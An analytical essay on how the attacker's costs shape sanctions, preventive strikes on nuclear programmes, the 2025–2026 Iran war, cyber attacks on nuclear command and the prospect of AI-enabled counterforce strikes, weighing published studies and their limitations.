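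The largest estimate of deaths comes from Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (The Lancet Global Health). They compared death rates in years with and without sanctions across 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, allowing for income, schooling, war and other influences. They gave more weight to unsanctioned cases that resembled sanctioned ones. Death rates in their data were not already rising before sanctions began, but rose afterwards and kept rising. They also used each country's votes at the United Nations to predict whether the United States or the European Union would sanction it, reasoning that the votes themselves do not affect health.

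By one estimate, sanctions raise deaths among children under five by about 9% and among people aged 60 to 80 by about 2%. Sanctions imposed by the United States or the EU without the UN caused an estimated 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95% confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677), compared with about 106,000 a year from battles. American sanctions seem to account for most of the effect.

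The confidence interval covers only statistical error and assumes that the method is right. There are several reasons to doubt a simple causal reading:

- Governments that attract sanctions may also run their countries badly. The comparison of UN votes is meant to deal with this, but a government at odds with Washington may also receive less American aid and investment, which could raise mortality without any sanctions.
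- The main measure records only whether a country was under sanctions. A travel ban on a few generals can therefore count the same as an embargo. Sanctions that restricted no trade or finance were also linked to higher mortality in four of the seven age groups, which is hard to explain unless they came with other pressures or the countries had other troubles.
- The total comes from applying an average effect to every sanctioned country. The estimate equals 3.6% of all deaths in those countries, which implies almost 16 million deaths a year there from all causes, roughly a quarter of the world total. Much of the figure therefore depends on whether the average holds in very populous countries.

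Iran raises a further doubt, because its life expectancy shows no clear break when sanctions changed, though it has been under some of the longest and broadest sanctions in the world. *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* (Majdzadeh, 2026), which reports this, doesn't conclude that the sanctions were harmless. A 20-year study of Iran found repeated pressure on the supply and price of medicines, and families and the health system may have absorbed much of it.

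Research within a single country can rule out some of these problems. Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann's *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (2023) describes a study of American sanctions on mines controlled by armed groups in eastern Congo. The study compared places near the mines with places farther away, before and after the sanctions, and found that infant mortality rose where families lost mining income.

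Experts disagree about how much sanctions contributed to Venezuela's economic collapse. A 2026 paper by Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles argued that most of the fall in incomes came before the sanctions and that the decline did not speed up afterwards. Rodríguez (2026), in *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse*, calls both claims false and says that they ignore the price of oil. In *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis*, he adds that his opponents' projections imply that Venezuela's GDP would have fallen by 98% without sanctions. If so, the projections are seriously flawed, but that does not establish how much harm the sanctions did. Rodríguez also has a stake in the debate, since he owns a consultancy, directs a non-profit called Oil for Venezuela and has served as an expert witness in litigation about the country.

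Even if the true number of deaths were only a tenth of 564,258, it would be about 56,000 a year, more than most bombing campaigns kill, and nearly all of the dead would be on the target's side. Weisbrot argued in the Los Angeles Times (2025) that sanctions offer "the deadly impact of war, even against civilians, without the political cost". An air strike leaves bodies and a crater, and investigators can ask who ordered it. When a child dies because a hospital has run out of medicine, nobody can be sure that sanctions were the cause, so it is harder to arouse the kind of public concern that made Obama tighten the rules for drone strikes.

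Children and the elderly also have little influence over the policies that the sender wants to change. Pape argued that rulers can shift the burden of sanctions onto opponents and people without political rights, while nationalism makes many others willing to endure it. If so, sanctions can kill people without changing the target government's policies.

### Before, during and instead of war

In 1919, while promoting the League of Nations, President Woodrow Wilson promised that a "peaceful, silent, deadly remedy" would make force unnecessary. League members agreed to cut off trade and finance with any state that went to war in breach of the League's rules. In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder traces this idea to the Allied blockade of the First World War, which contributed to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths. The planners of the League's sanctions hoped that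 the memory of hunger would be enough to deter aggressors.

The League's record with sanctions was mixed. Its threats are often credited with stopping small wars in the Balkans in 1921 and 1925, but Pape argues that Yugoslavia backed down because of an Italian military threat, and Greece because of a naval demonstration that the League chose instead of sanctions. The League did sanction Italy in 1935 for invading Ethiopia, but left out oil, and Italy completed its conquest the following year.

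Mulder also argues that the fear of blockade made the 1930s more dangerous. Germany, Italy and Japan tried to become self-sufficient, and conquering land with raw materials was one way to do it. In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets, which soon cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan's leaders expected their fleet to run short of fuel and attacked in December. This resembles the bargaining model in which a state fights before its position gets worse, except that sanctions were weakening the target, which struck first.

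Later data also link sanctions to fighting. In *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* (2007), David Lektzian and Christopher Sprecher tested whether sanctions help states avoid military conflict by showing resolve. They found instead that a militarised dispute between two states became more likely after one had sanctioned the other. The same quarrel could have caused both the sanctions and the dispute, so this does not show that sanctions lead to war, but it does count against the idea that sanctions usually replace war.

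Most sanctions do not lead to fighting. The United States had sanctions in 113 countries in 2023, and Trump ordered military strikes on seven countries in the first year of his second term. Cuba has been under an American embargo since the early 1960s without a war. It is rarely possible to know whether a government would have used force if sanctions had not been available, because governments impose many sanctions in disputes they would never have fought over.

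In a serious dispute, sanctions may only delay the use of force. The UN imposed an embargo on Iraq in August 1990. That December, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that it would probably make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait but could take one to two years, and the bombing of Iraq began the next month.

The U.S. Treasury credits sanctions with bringing Iran's government to the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement. In 2018 the first Trump administration left the agreement and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran then expanded its enrichment, and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. The sanctions had been strong enough to win a concession, but Iran learned from their return that a concession would not end them for good.

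## When have states tried to disarm a rival, and when have they held back?

Sanctions can disarm a rival only if its government agrees to give up its weapons. A stronger state can try to disarm it by force instead, as the United States did when it bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. If low losses encourage the use of force, states should be most tempted to attack in this way when the rival has no comparable weapon. The closest historical case is the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

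### The American nuclear monopoly

Several prominent people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb project, argued in early 1946 that a realistic government would destroy any unfriendly country's means of making atomic weapons before they became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted Washington to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear energy. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then in opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order Soviet forces out of Berlin and eastern Germany, and raze Soviet cities if they refused. The historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war, an attack on a rival before it becomes dangerous, became widespread in the United States, though leaders were often "cryptic" about it.

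The United States had just nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, when only around 30 bombers could carry them. A crew of 39 needed about two days to assemble each bomb. Even so, these bombers were the main American striking force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*.

In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another four million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. Planners thought they might have to retreat as far as North Africa and fight their way back. The historian David Holloway writes that they expected campaigns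 like those of 1944–45 to decide the war.

A smaller attack on the Soviet bomb project alone would have needed better intelligence than the United States had. American officials knew little about where the project's plants were, and Holloway notes that the first Soviet test came several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. Officials who didn't expect a Soviet bomb until the 1950s also had less reason to hurry.

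The expected losses were therefore large, although they would have fallen mainly on Soviet civilians and on the European allies whose countries the Red Army could occupy. There were also moral and political objections. Gentile describes an American ideal of "never throwing the first blow". NSC-68, a secret policy review written in April 1950, after the monopoly had ended, judged that an atomic attack would not make Moscow capitulate and might leave it in control of most of Eurasia. It also called preventive war unacceptable to most Americans. That September President Truman said publicly that preventive wars were for dictators. His government had just disowned a speech by the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, that called for a war to compel peace, and it soon suspended a general who told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb plants in a week.

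Washington also tried disarmament by agreement. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the proposals that led to the Baruch Plan of June 1946. The plan would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

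The American atomic monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin for almost 11 months from June 1948. Truman replied with an airlift and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Both the likely losses in a war and moral objections weighed against an American first strike, so the case cannot show which mattered more. Later writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have used it to think about how a state would behave with a weapon its rivals could not answer, but it is weak evidence on that question.

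### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Since 1949, governments have mostly considered disarming rivals that had not yet built a bomb. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state targeted nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Many of these came during wars already under way, such as the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s.

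Israel twice attacked rivals' reactors without warning. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. In September 2007 it bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar. It lost no aircraft in either raid, and few governments condemned the second. Syria never rebuilt the reactor, but the results in Iraq are more disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff.

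Most of the governments in the table below considered an attack but did not carry it out. They held back for the reasons Fuhrmann gives, and in most cases for others too.

| Nuclear programme | State that considered attacking | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, early 1960s | United States | No attack | Military costs looked too high |
| South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | No attack | Washington declined to help |
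| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Attack | Feared that Iraq would use a bomb |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India | Called off at the last minute | Feared international condemnation |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | No attack | Military costs, then a negotiated agreement |
| Syria, 2007 | United States | No attack | Feared political "blowback" |

The North Korean case shows how much a coercing state's own losses can matter. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said the administration had been prepared to risk a war. But American commanders had estimated that a full war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first 90 days.

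The Syrian reactor allows a closer comparison, because two states considered bombing it within a few months of each other. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the mission would be easy ("The Air Force could destroy the target, no sweat"), but he refused to bomb a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification. American intelligence agencies were also unsure that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel, which had fought several wars with Syria, bombed the reactor itself. Either state would have lost few or no lives in the attack, so their decisions differed because Israel feared a Syrian bomb more.

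In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) examined every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attacks. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and they were willing to accept serious consequences to prevent this. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote that a state typically attacks another's nuclear sites only if the two have a history of violent conflict.

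The link with past conflict is statistically strong. The estimated coefficient is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If there were no link, a result at least this far from zero would occur by chance about five times in a thousand. Other researchers got the same numbers when they reran the original code, according to FORRT's record of *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. This confirms the calculation but does not show that a different statistical model would produce a similar result.

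The finding about retaliation is harder to reconcile with the table, in which officials often cited the losses an attack would bring. Governments may exaggerate those losses when they explain why they did nothing. Researchers also cannot observe what a government expected to lose, and a poor measure of expected losses would make them look less important than they were. Both kinds of evidence are consistent with the idea that a government will attack despite heavy expected losses if it thinks its survival is at stake, but will hold back if it feels little threat, even when it expects no losses. Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, for example, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. Lower losses would then matter most for governments that are worried by a rival's programme but not desperate.

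### Iran, June 2025

Iran and Israel had been enemies for decades but first fired directly at each other's territory in April 2024. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and commanders. The United States joined on 22 June. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordo and Natanz, the site that Stuxnet had sabotaged, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran gave notice before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar in response, and nobody was killed. A ceasefire followed within two days.

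The United States suffered almost no casualties in this effort to disarm Iran, though about a thousand Iranians and some 30 Israelis died in the 12 days of war. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear programme, but Iran had stored highly enriched uranium underground and refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. In February 2026 Trump told Congress that Iran had restarted the programme, and four days later the United States and Israel attacked again.

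### The 2026 war as a disarming campaign

On 4 March 2026 the president's press secretary listed four aims for the new campaign, according to the White House's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026): to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles and missile industry, annihilate its navy, stop its allied militias from destabilising the region, and guarantee that it could never obtain a nuclear weapon. The first two are plainly forcible disarmament. Other goals, including a change of government, came up at various times.

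The campaign had struck more than 13,000 targets and damaged or destroyed over 155 Iranian vessels by 6 April, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East. In March the White House said that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by roughly 90% since the start of the war (Asianet Newsable's *US Operation Epic Fury cuts Iran's missile capability by 90%*). When a ceasefire began in April, the U.S. Department of War announced that its goals "have been accomplished".

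Iran still had enough missiles and drones to hit targets closer than the United States. The Straits Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026) reports that Iran damaged more than a dozen American bases, the embassy compound in Riyadh and a valuable radar aircraft parked in Saudi Arabia. The deadliest attack on American soldiers was a drone strike in Kuwait that killed six. Three more died on 17 July when a missile hit a base in Jordan, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Database Shows More Than 200 US Casualties in Iran War* (2026). This resembles the search for other targets that Gartzke predicted. AsiaOne's *16 US service members have died in the Iran war* (2026) observed that an air war can kill Americans even if none of them fight on Iranian soil.

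The ceasefire collapsed in early July. Frank reports that 417 Americans were wounded in the first campaign and 448 between 7 July and late October, after the Pentagon had declared success. These figures may be too low, because Turse (2026), in *U.S. Casualties in Iran Are Still Rising*, found that the official count in June omitted hundreds of known casualties.

Iranian losses were far heavier. Estimates of the dead range from about 3,400, by the United Nations, to 7,650, by the human rights group Hengaw, which counts most of them as military. With 23 Americans dead, that is roughly 150 to 330 Iranian deaths per American death. An American missile that hit a school on the first day killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The war also spread to Lebanon, where the health ministry has counted more than 4,300 deaths.

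In December 2026 the war was in its tenth month, and it had met its aims only in part:

- **Missiles and navy.** Iran could launch far fewer missiles and had lost most of its larger ships. It still contested the Strait of Hormuz, and CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported its claims that several tankers had struck mines there that week.
- **Allied militias.** The Houthis began a new offensive in Yemen in September and attacked Saudi Arabia in October.
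- **Nuclear weapons.** Iran had not built a bomb. But in November it ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad, and the two sides disputed how badly the strikes had damaged its sites (International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026)). UN inspectors were still asking for access to a key site, according to CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site*.

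Talks had stalled, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though at a lower level than in the spring (ABC News' *Ball in America's court, Araghchi says amid stalled peace talks* (2026)). Trump had come to rely on a naval blockade, which he praised for working "without even using major force".

The war cost the United States more in money than in lives. The Straits Times reported that by mid-June Moody's analysts put the total for American taxpayers and consumers at $132 billion or more, and that households had paid about $460 each in extra fuel costs. Fuhrmann had warned years earlier that Iran might answer an attack by closing the strait. Iran's mild reply in June 2025 may have made that warning easier to discount, although nobody outside the administration knows how its members weighed the risk. In the bargaining model's terms, the sender's cost of war was low on the first night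 and much higher by summer.

### The neutron bomb

In Iran, the attacker's own low losses made force more attractive. A weapon that does less damage around its target can also be easier to use, and a public dispute over this possibility began in the late 1970s.

The neutron bomb is a small nuclear weapon that releases more of its energy as radiation, and less as blast and heat, than an ordinary one. The United States developed it to stop a Soviet tank invasion of West Germany. A one-kiloton neutron warhead could disable tank crews about as far away as an ordinary ten-kiloton warhead, while destroying much less of the surrounding towns. NATO's existing nuclear weapons would have wrecked the country they were meant to defend, so Soviet leaders had reason to doubt NATO would fire them.

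After the *Washington Post* revealed the neutron bomb project in June 1977, critics argued that a less destructive bomb would tempt leaders to cross the line between conventional and nuclear war. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called it a symbol of the perversion of thought. Moscow campaigned against it as a capitalist weapon that killed people and spared property. Its defenders replied that NATO could deter an invasion better with a threat it might carry out. Both sides agreed that lower damage would make the weapon more usable, but they disagreed about whether this would make war more or less likely.

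President Carter postponed production of neutron warheads in April 1978, partly because no European government would publicly agree to accept them. President Reagan ordered production in 1981 but kept the warheads in the United States, and his successors retired them unused, so nobody learned whether leaders would have fired them more readily than other nuclear weapons. The dispute does show that political opposition to a weapon that looks too easy to use can keep it out of service, at least when it would be based on an ally's territory and the ally's voters object.

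### Disabling a rival's nuclear command

No state is known to have shut down another's nuclear forces by hacking, so evidence about whether leaders would try has to come from simulations. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71% of the players were American, and 56% were professionals with at least 15 years' experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

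The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a cyber tool that could probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time, and whether the team learned that the neighbour had such a tool against it. Either condition, both or neither could apply to a team. The teams first faced a limited crisis, in which the neighbour took over a disputed border region. In the second crisis, which 95 of the teams played, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

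| Who had the tool | Used it in the first crisis | Used it in the second crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Both sides | About half as many | 92% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour, or nobody | Not available | Just over 30% planned such an attack anyway | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, about eight did, and all of them had the tool. If the tool had made no difference, the chance of that happening would have been under 1%. The difference between the 21% and the 11% comes from only a few teams and could easily be due to chance.

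Many players chose the tool because they thought it less escalatory than an air strike, but it often led to more force. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned a counterforce campaign, meaning an attack on the neighbour's nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. Twenty relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other means, such as air strikes or special forces, and four planned to attack without it. One player called the tool an "open possibility to disable nuclear forces conventionally". Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because players trusted their own tool and played down the neighbour's, although the instructions gave almost the same warnings about both.

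Fear of the neighbour's tool restrained some teams in the first crisis. Teams that had the tool but were also vulnerable to it used it about half as often as teams that only had the tool. This restraint disappeared once the neighbour had invaded and seemed about to launch. The threat of retaliation in kind may therefore protect nuclear command systems in a minor dispute but fail in the kind of crisis where protection matters most.

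The game probably overstates how often a government would attack, at least in peacetime. Nobody played the neighbour, so no team had to face its response. The researchers deliberately made the tool stronger than any a hacker is likely to have. Both crises also began with the neighbour's aggression, so the players were defending their country rather than exploiting an advantage over a weaker one. In a survey, however, at least 40% of players said they would have used more cyber operations if the two countries had been unequal.

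Some teams that feared the tool prepared to launch without orders from the top, either by giving junior commanders authority to retaliate or by planning to automate the decision. One team told the neighbour about this as a warning. Such steps make a country harder to disarm but raise the risk that it launches by mistake. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) adds that the danger depends on how a network is built, because a highly centralised command system is efficient but has a few points whose loss could disable it.

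## Could AI make disarming or sabotaging a rival nearly costless?

Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when the United States bombed it, but a large nuclear power could respond by destroying American cities. Some analysts think AI could remove this danger by the mid-2030s, mainly by making the necessary equipment cheap. Others expect the danger to remain despite almost any advance in AI. AI is changing sabotage sooner, because the newest systems are already skilled at hacking.

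### What a disarming strike would take

Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, the retaliation that a state could still carry out after an attack. An attacker therefore has to deal with nearly every enemy weapon at about the same moment. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things it would have to do:

- keep the rival from launching its missiles as soon as its sensors detect the attack
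- find and destroy its missile submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers, the heavy trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles
- destroy its silos, which are easy to locate but can survive anything except a very close hit
- shoot down any missiles that survive
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons

Submarines are probably the hardest part of disarming a rival. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that submarines have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Each can carry as many as 200 warheads, so one surviving submarine could ruin the attacker's plan. Mobile launchers are also hard to find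 because they hide in tunnels and under bridges or netting, and they can move in short bursts at night or under cloud.

Silos have become much easier to destroy. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% in 2017. At those rates, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. Firing two at each in 2017 would have left about two, if each warhead succeeded or failed independently.

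Lieber and Press think that better sensors are also making weapons harder to hide. They point out that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, finds this part of their case less certain. Current data on submarines are secret, so Lieber and Press had to rely on Cold War evidence. They also showed how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, but acknowledged that the result does not apply to countries as large as Russia and China.

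### When interceptors cost less than missiles

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the high price of missile defence has protected nuclear arsenals more than physics has. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other side pays to counter it. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so each dollar spent on missiles forces the other side to spend ten on defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the other side would need to spend only ten cents for each dollar spent on missiles.

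The table shows the cost of stopping 100 new missiles, which cost the rival $100 million. The first and last rows use Pimpale's prices. The last column allows for interceptors that often miss. Pimpale writes in a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, that the United States has 44 interceptors for defending its territory, each with a 55% chance of a hit. At that rate, four interceptors would have a 96% chance of stopping one missile.

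| Price of an interceptor | One interceptor per missile | Four interceptors per missile |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $1 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| $100,000 | $10 million | $40 million |

Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, which would bring his $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile. Defence would then cost as much as attack at best, and four times as much if each missile required four interceptors. The interceptor would have to become a hundred times cheaper, at $100,000, to reverse the ratio in his example.

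Even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, because much of their spending pays for office work that AI might do. Research and overheads make up about 50–70% of their spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. The rest of the saving would have to come from factories and suppliers. Pimpale thinks some of it could, because a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

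The attacker might not need to win the contest over cost outright, however, because if it struck first, its interceptors would face only the missiles it had failed to destroy. Pimpale considers a defence against an intact arsenal implausible, but he thinks one could stop nearly all of a few dozen surviving warheads. He proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. But because they would be circling the Earth, most would be too far away to intercept any particular launch.

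Pimpale also expects AI to make it cheaper to find weapons. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and lasers in orbit might detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Neither could follow a submarine for long, so underwater drones would have to take over. Trucks are easier to find, and he thinks a country could already build the satellites for that without AI.

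Cheaper sensors and interceptors would save the attacker money and, if they worked, reduce the number of its own people likely to die in retaliation. They would not reduce deaths in the target country.

The plan has a weakness that Pimpale partly acknowledges. A strike is easiest in peacetime and without warning, when most submarines are in port and most mobile launchers are in their garages. But nobody can hide thousands of interceptors, which he thinks would take three to five years to build. A rival that saw them being built could send more submarines to sea and spread out its launchers, which would make surprise much less useful.

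### How many people a precise strike would kill

A strike that protected the attacker could still kill millions of people in the target country. *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks* (Philippe and Stepanov, 2023) simulated an attack on about 270 silos in three new Chinese missile fields, with two 300-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level on each silo, using the weather from every day of 2021. In these simulations, fallout killed an average of 4.6 million people in China even if people took shelter, and almost 14 million on the worst day. Most of the deaths came from strikes on the field near Ordos, because the winds there often blow towards Beijing.

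Pimpale estimates that a precise strike with very small warheads would kill only tens of thousands of people. His longer essay shows that this estimate is his own, although his article gives it straight after a reference to Lieber and Press. He cites them for the claim that a warhead accurate to about 50 metres could destroy a hardened silo with an explosion of only 5 kilotons. He adds that 0.3 kilotons would be enough with an accuracy of 10 to 15 metres, and judges that the dead would then probably be limited to military personnel at the sites.

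Lieber and Press (2016) write in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that accurate weapons allow strikes with almost no fallout and far fewer deaths. A 0.3-kiloton warhead releases a thousandth of the energy of a 300-kiloton one, so it should produce roughly a thousandth of the fallout. Ludvik notes that, in Lieber and Press's analysis, an accurate low-yield warhead could also destroy a silo while exploding high enough to avoid fallout. Exploding above the ground may help less than they expect, since Philippe and Stepanov calculate that a burst close enough to destroy a silo would, on average, still create half as much fallout as one at ground level.

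The estimate depends on weapons that did not exist when Lieber and Press wrote in 2017. Short- and medium-range missiles were accurate to 50 metres by then, but intercontinental ones were not. An attacker would also have to hit bomber bases, which tend to be nearer cities than silos are. A 1986 study of an attack on the United States estimated that blast around its bomber bases alone would kill 4.2 to 6.7 million people. Small, accurate warheads would reduce that number too, but small errors at such sites could push deaths above Pimpale's figure.

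More accurate warheads would mainly reduce deaths on the target's side. They would protect the attacker only by destroying more of the weapons the target could use to retaliate.

### What a 95% success leaves behind

The attacker's own losses depend on how many of its rival's warheads survive the strike. Lieber and Press (2023) wrote in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* that China was on course to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and that the Pentagon projected at least 1,500 by 2035. An American Affairs article estimates that a 300-kiloton warhead on a major American city would kill about 200,000 people immediately and seriously injure another 400,000. The table combines these figures, assuming that an American strike destroys 95% of China's warheads and that China fires the rest at cities.

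| Chinese warheads | Left after the strike | American dead, no missile defence | American dead if defences stop 95% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | About 18 | 3.5 million | 175,000 |
| 700 | 35 | 7 million | 350,000 |
| 1,500 | 75 | 15 million | 750,000 |

These numbers are rough, because later warheads would fall on smaller cities and kill fewer people, while the table counts only immediate deaths. Still, a strike that worked 95% of the time would be a catastrophe for the attacker without a missile defence far better than any that exists. Even with such a defence, the attacker could expect to lose more people than the United States lost in battle in Vietnam.

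The average also doesn't show how much depends on each submarine. If ten submarines were at sea and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all ten would be only 60%. To have a 95% chance of destroying all ten, it would need a 99.5% chance against each.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any government could be so sure that a disarming strike would work. It cannot test the strike in advance, so a president would have to fire hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons based on a prediction. The rival could also be using decoys that the AI had failed to recognise. Lalwani asks whether a president told that a system had located every Chinese weapon would believe it and be certain enough to act. Winter-Levy adds that ethical and political objections could still hold leaders back, as they did during the American nuclear monopoly.

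Their argument is strong, but it applies to some parts of the plan more than others. A navy can practise following real submarines, as the United States did in the Cold War, and engineers can test interceptors against their own missiles. Nobody can rehearse the whole attack or learn beforehand how the other side's commanders would react. Also, the uncertainty restrains only leaders who recognise it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes periods of hype in which people overestimate how well a new technology works. Players in the nuclear wargame by Schneider and colleagues were similarly overconfident.

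In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House institute, Penn political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that war is too competitive for intelligence alone to bring easy victories. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was brilliant but could have failed if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner. An AI might find the best plan available, but that plan could still fail. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and netting. Weisiger concludes that the first country to use very advanced AI in war would gain less than people expect.

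He considers a disarming nuclear strike irrational because hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them and launching them is easier than stopping them. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse both conditions, so the two disagree mainly about how AI will affect sensors and interceptors. Weisiger's argument about countermeasures is harder to answer. Pimpale himself estimates that a defender could hide its launchers from radar and cameras within weeks or months by building tunnels of metal mesh and fabric over remote roads. But he argues that the state with better AI would develop its next response faster, and that the defender's later steps, such as sealed tunnels that trap exhaust fumes, would be much more expensive.

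Winter-Levy expects the outcome to depend on whether AI advances faster than the threatened states adapt. He would worry more about better software for analysing existing satellite images and intercepted signals than about a large building programme. A rival might not notice the better software, which could give a dominant power a temporary advantage.

Weaker nuclear states have less money for such countermeasures. Lieber and Press expect the most powerful countries to be able to protect their arsenals while those with small ones struggle. But small arsenals have always been vulnerable, and Ludvik points out that no great power capable of a first strike has launched one in a crisis with a small nuclear power. He attributes this mostly to the small state's ability to do damage with conventional weapons, along with alliances, norms and geography. Cheaper interceptors would not protect South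 Korean cities from North Korean artillery, for example.

### AI systems as hackers

Attackers already lose almost none of their own people in cyber operations, so AI mainly reduces the money and skilled labour these operations require. Maschmeyer attributed the weakness of most hacking to the work it takes, so an AI system that did much of this work could make attacks faster and more numerous.

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Only selected organisations could use it, so that they could secure their software. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. In September its competitor OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic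 courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to release the model widely but at first let only trusted testers use its strongest hacking abilities.

Governments and companies expect these abilities to spread quickly. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a June warning from a group of allied intelligence agencies: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned organisations that they had only months to prepare. Some of these companies sell AI or security services and could profit from the alarm. They expect hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets, so easier hacking could raise the number of deaths on the target's side, even if each attack killed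 fewer people than a bomb would.

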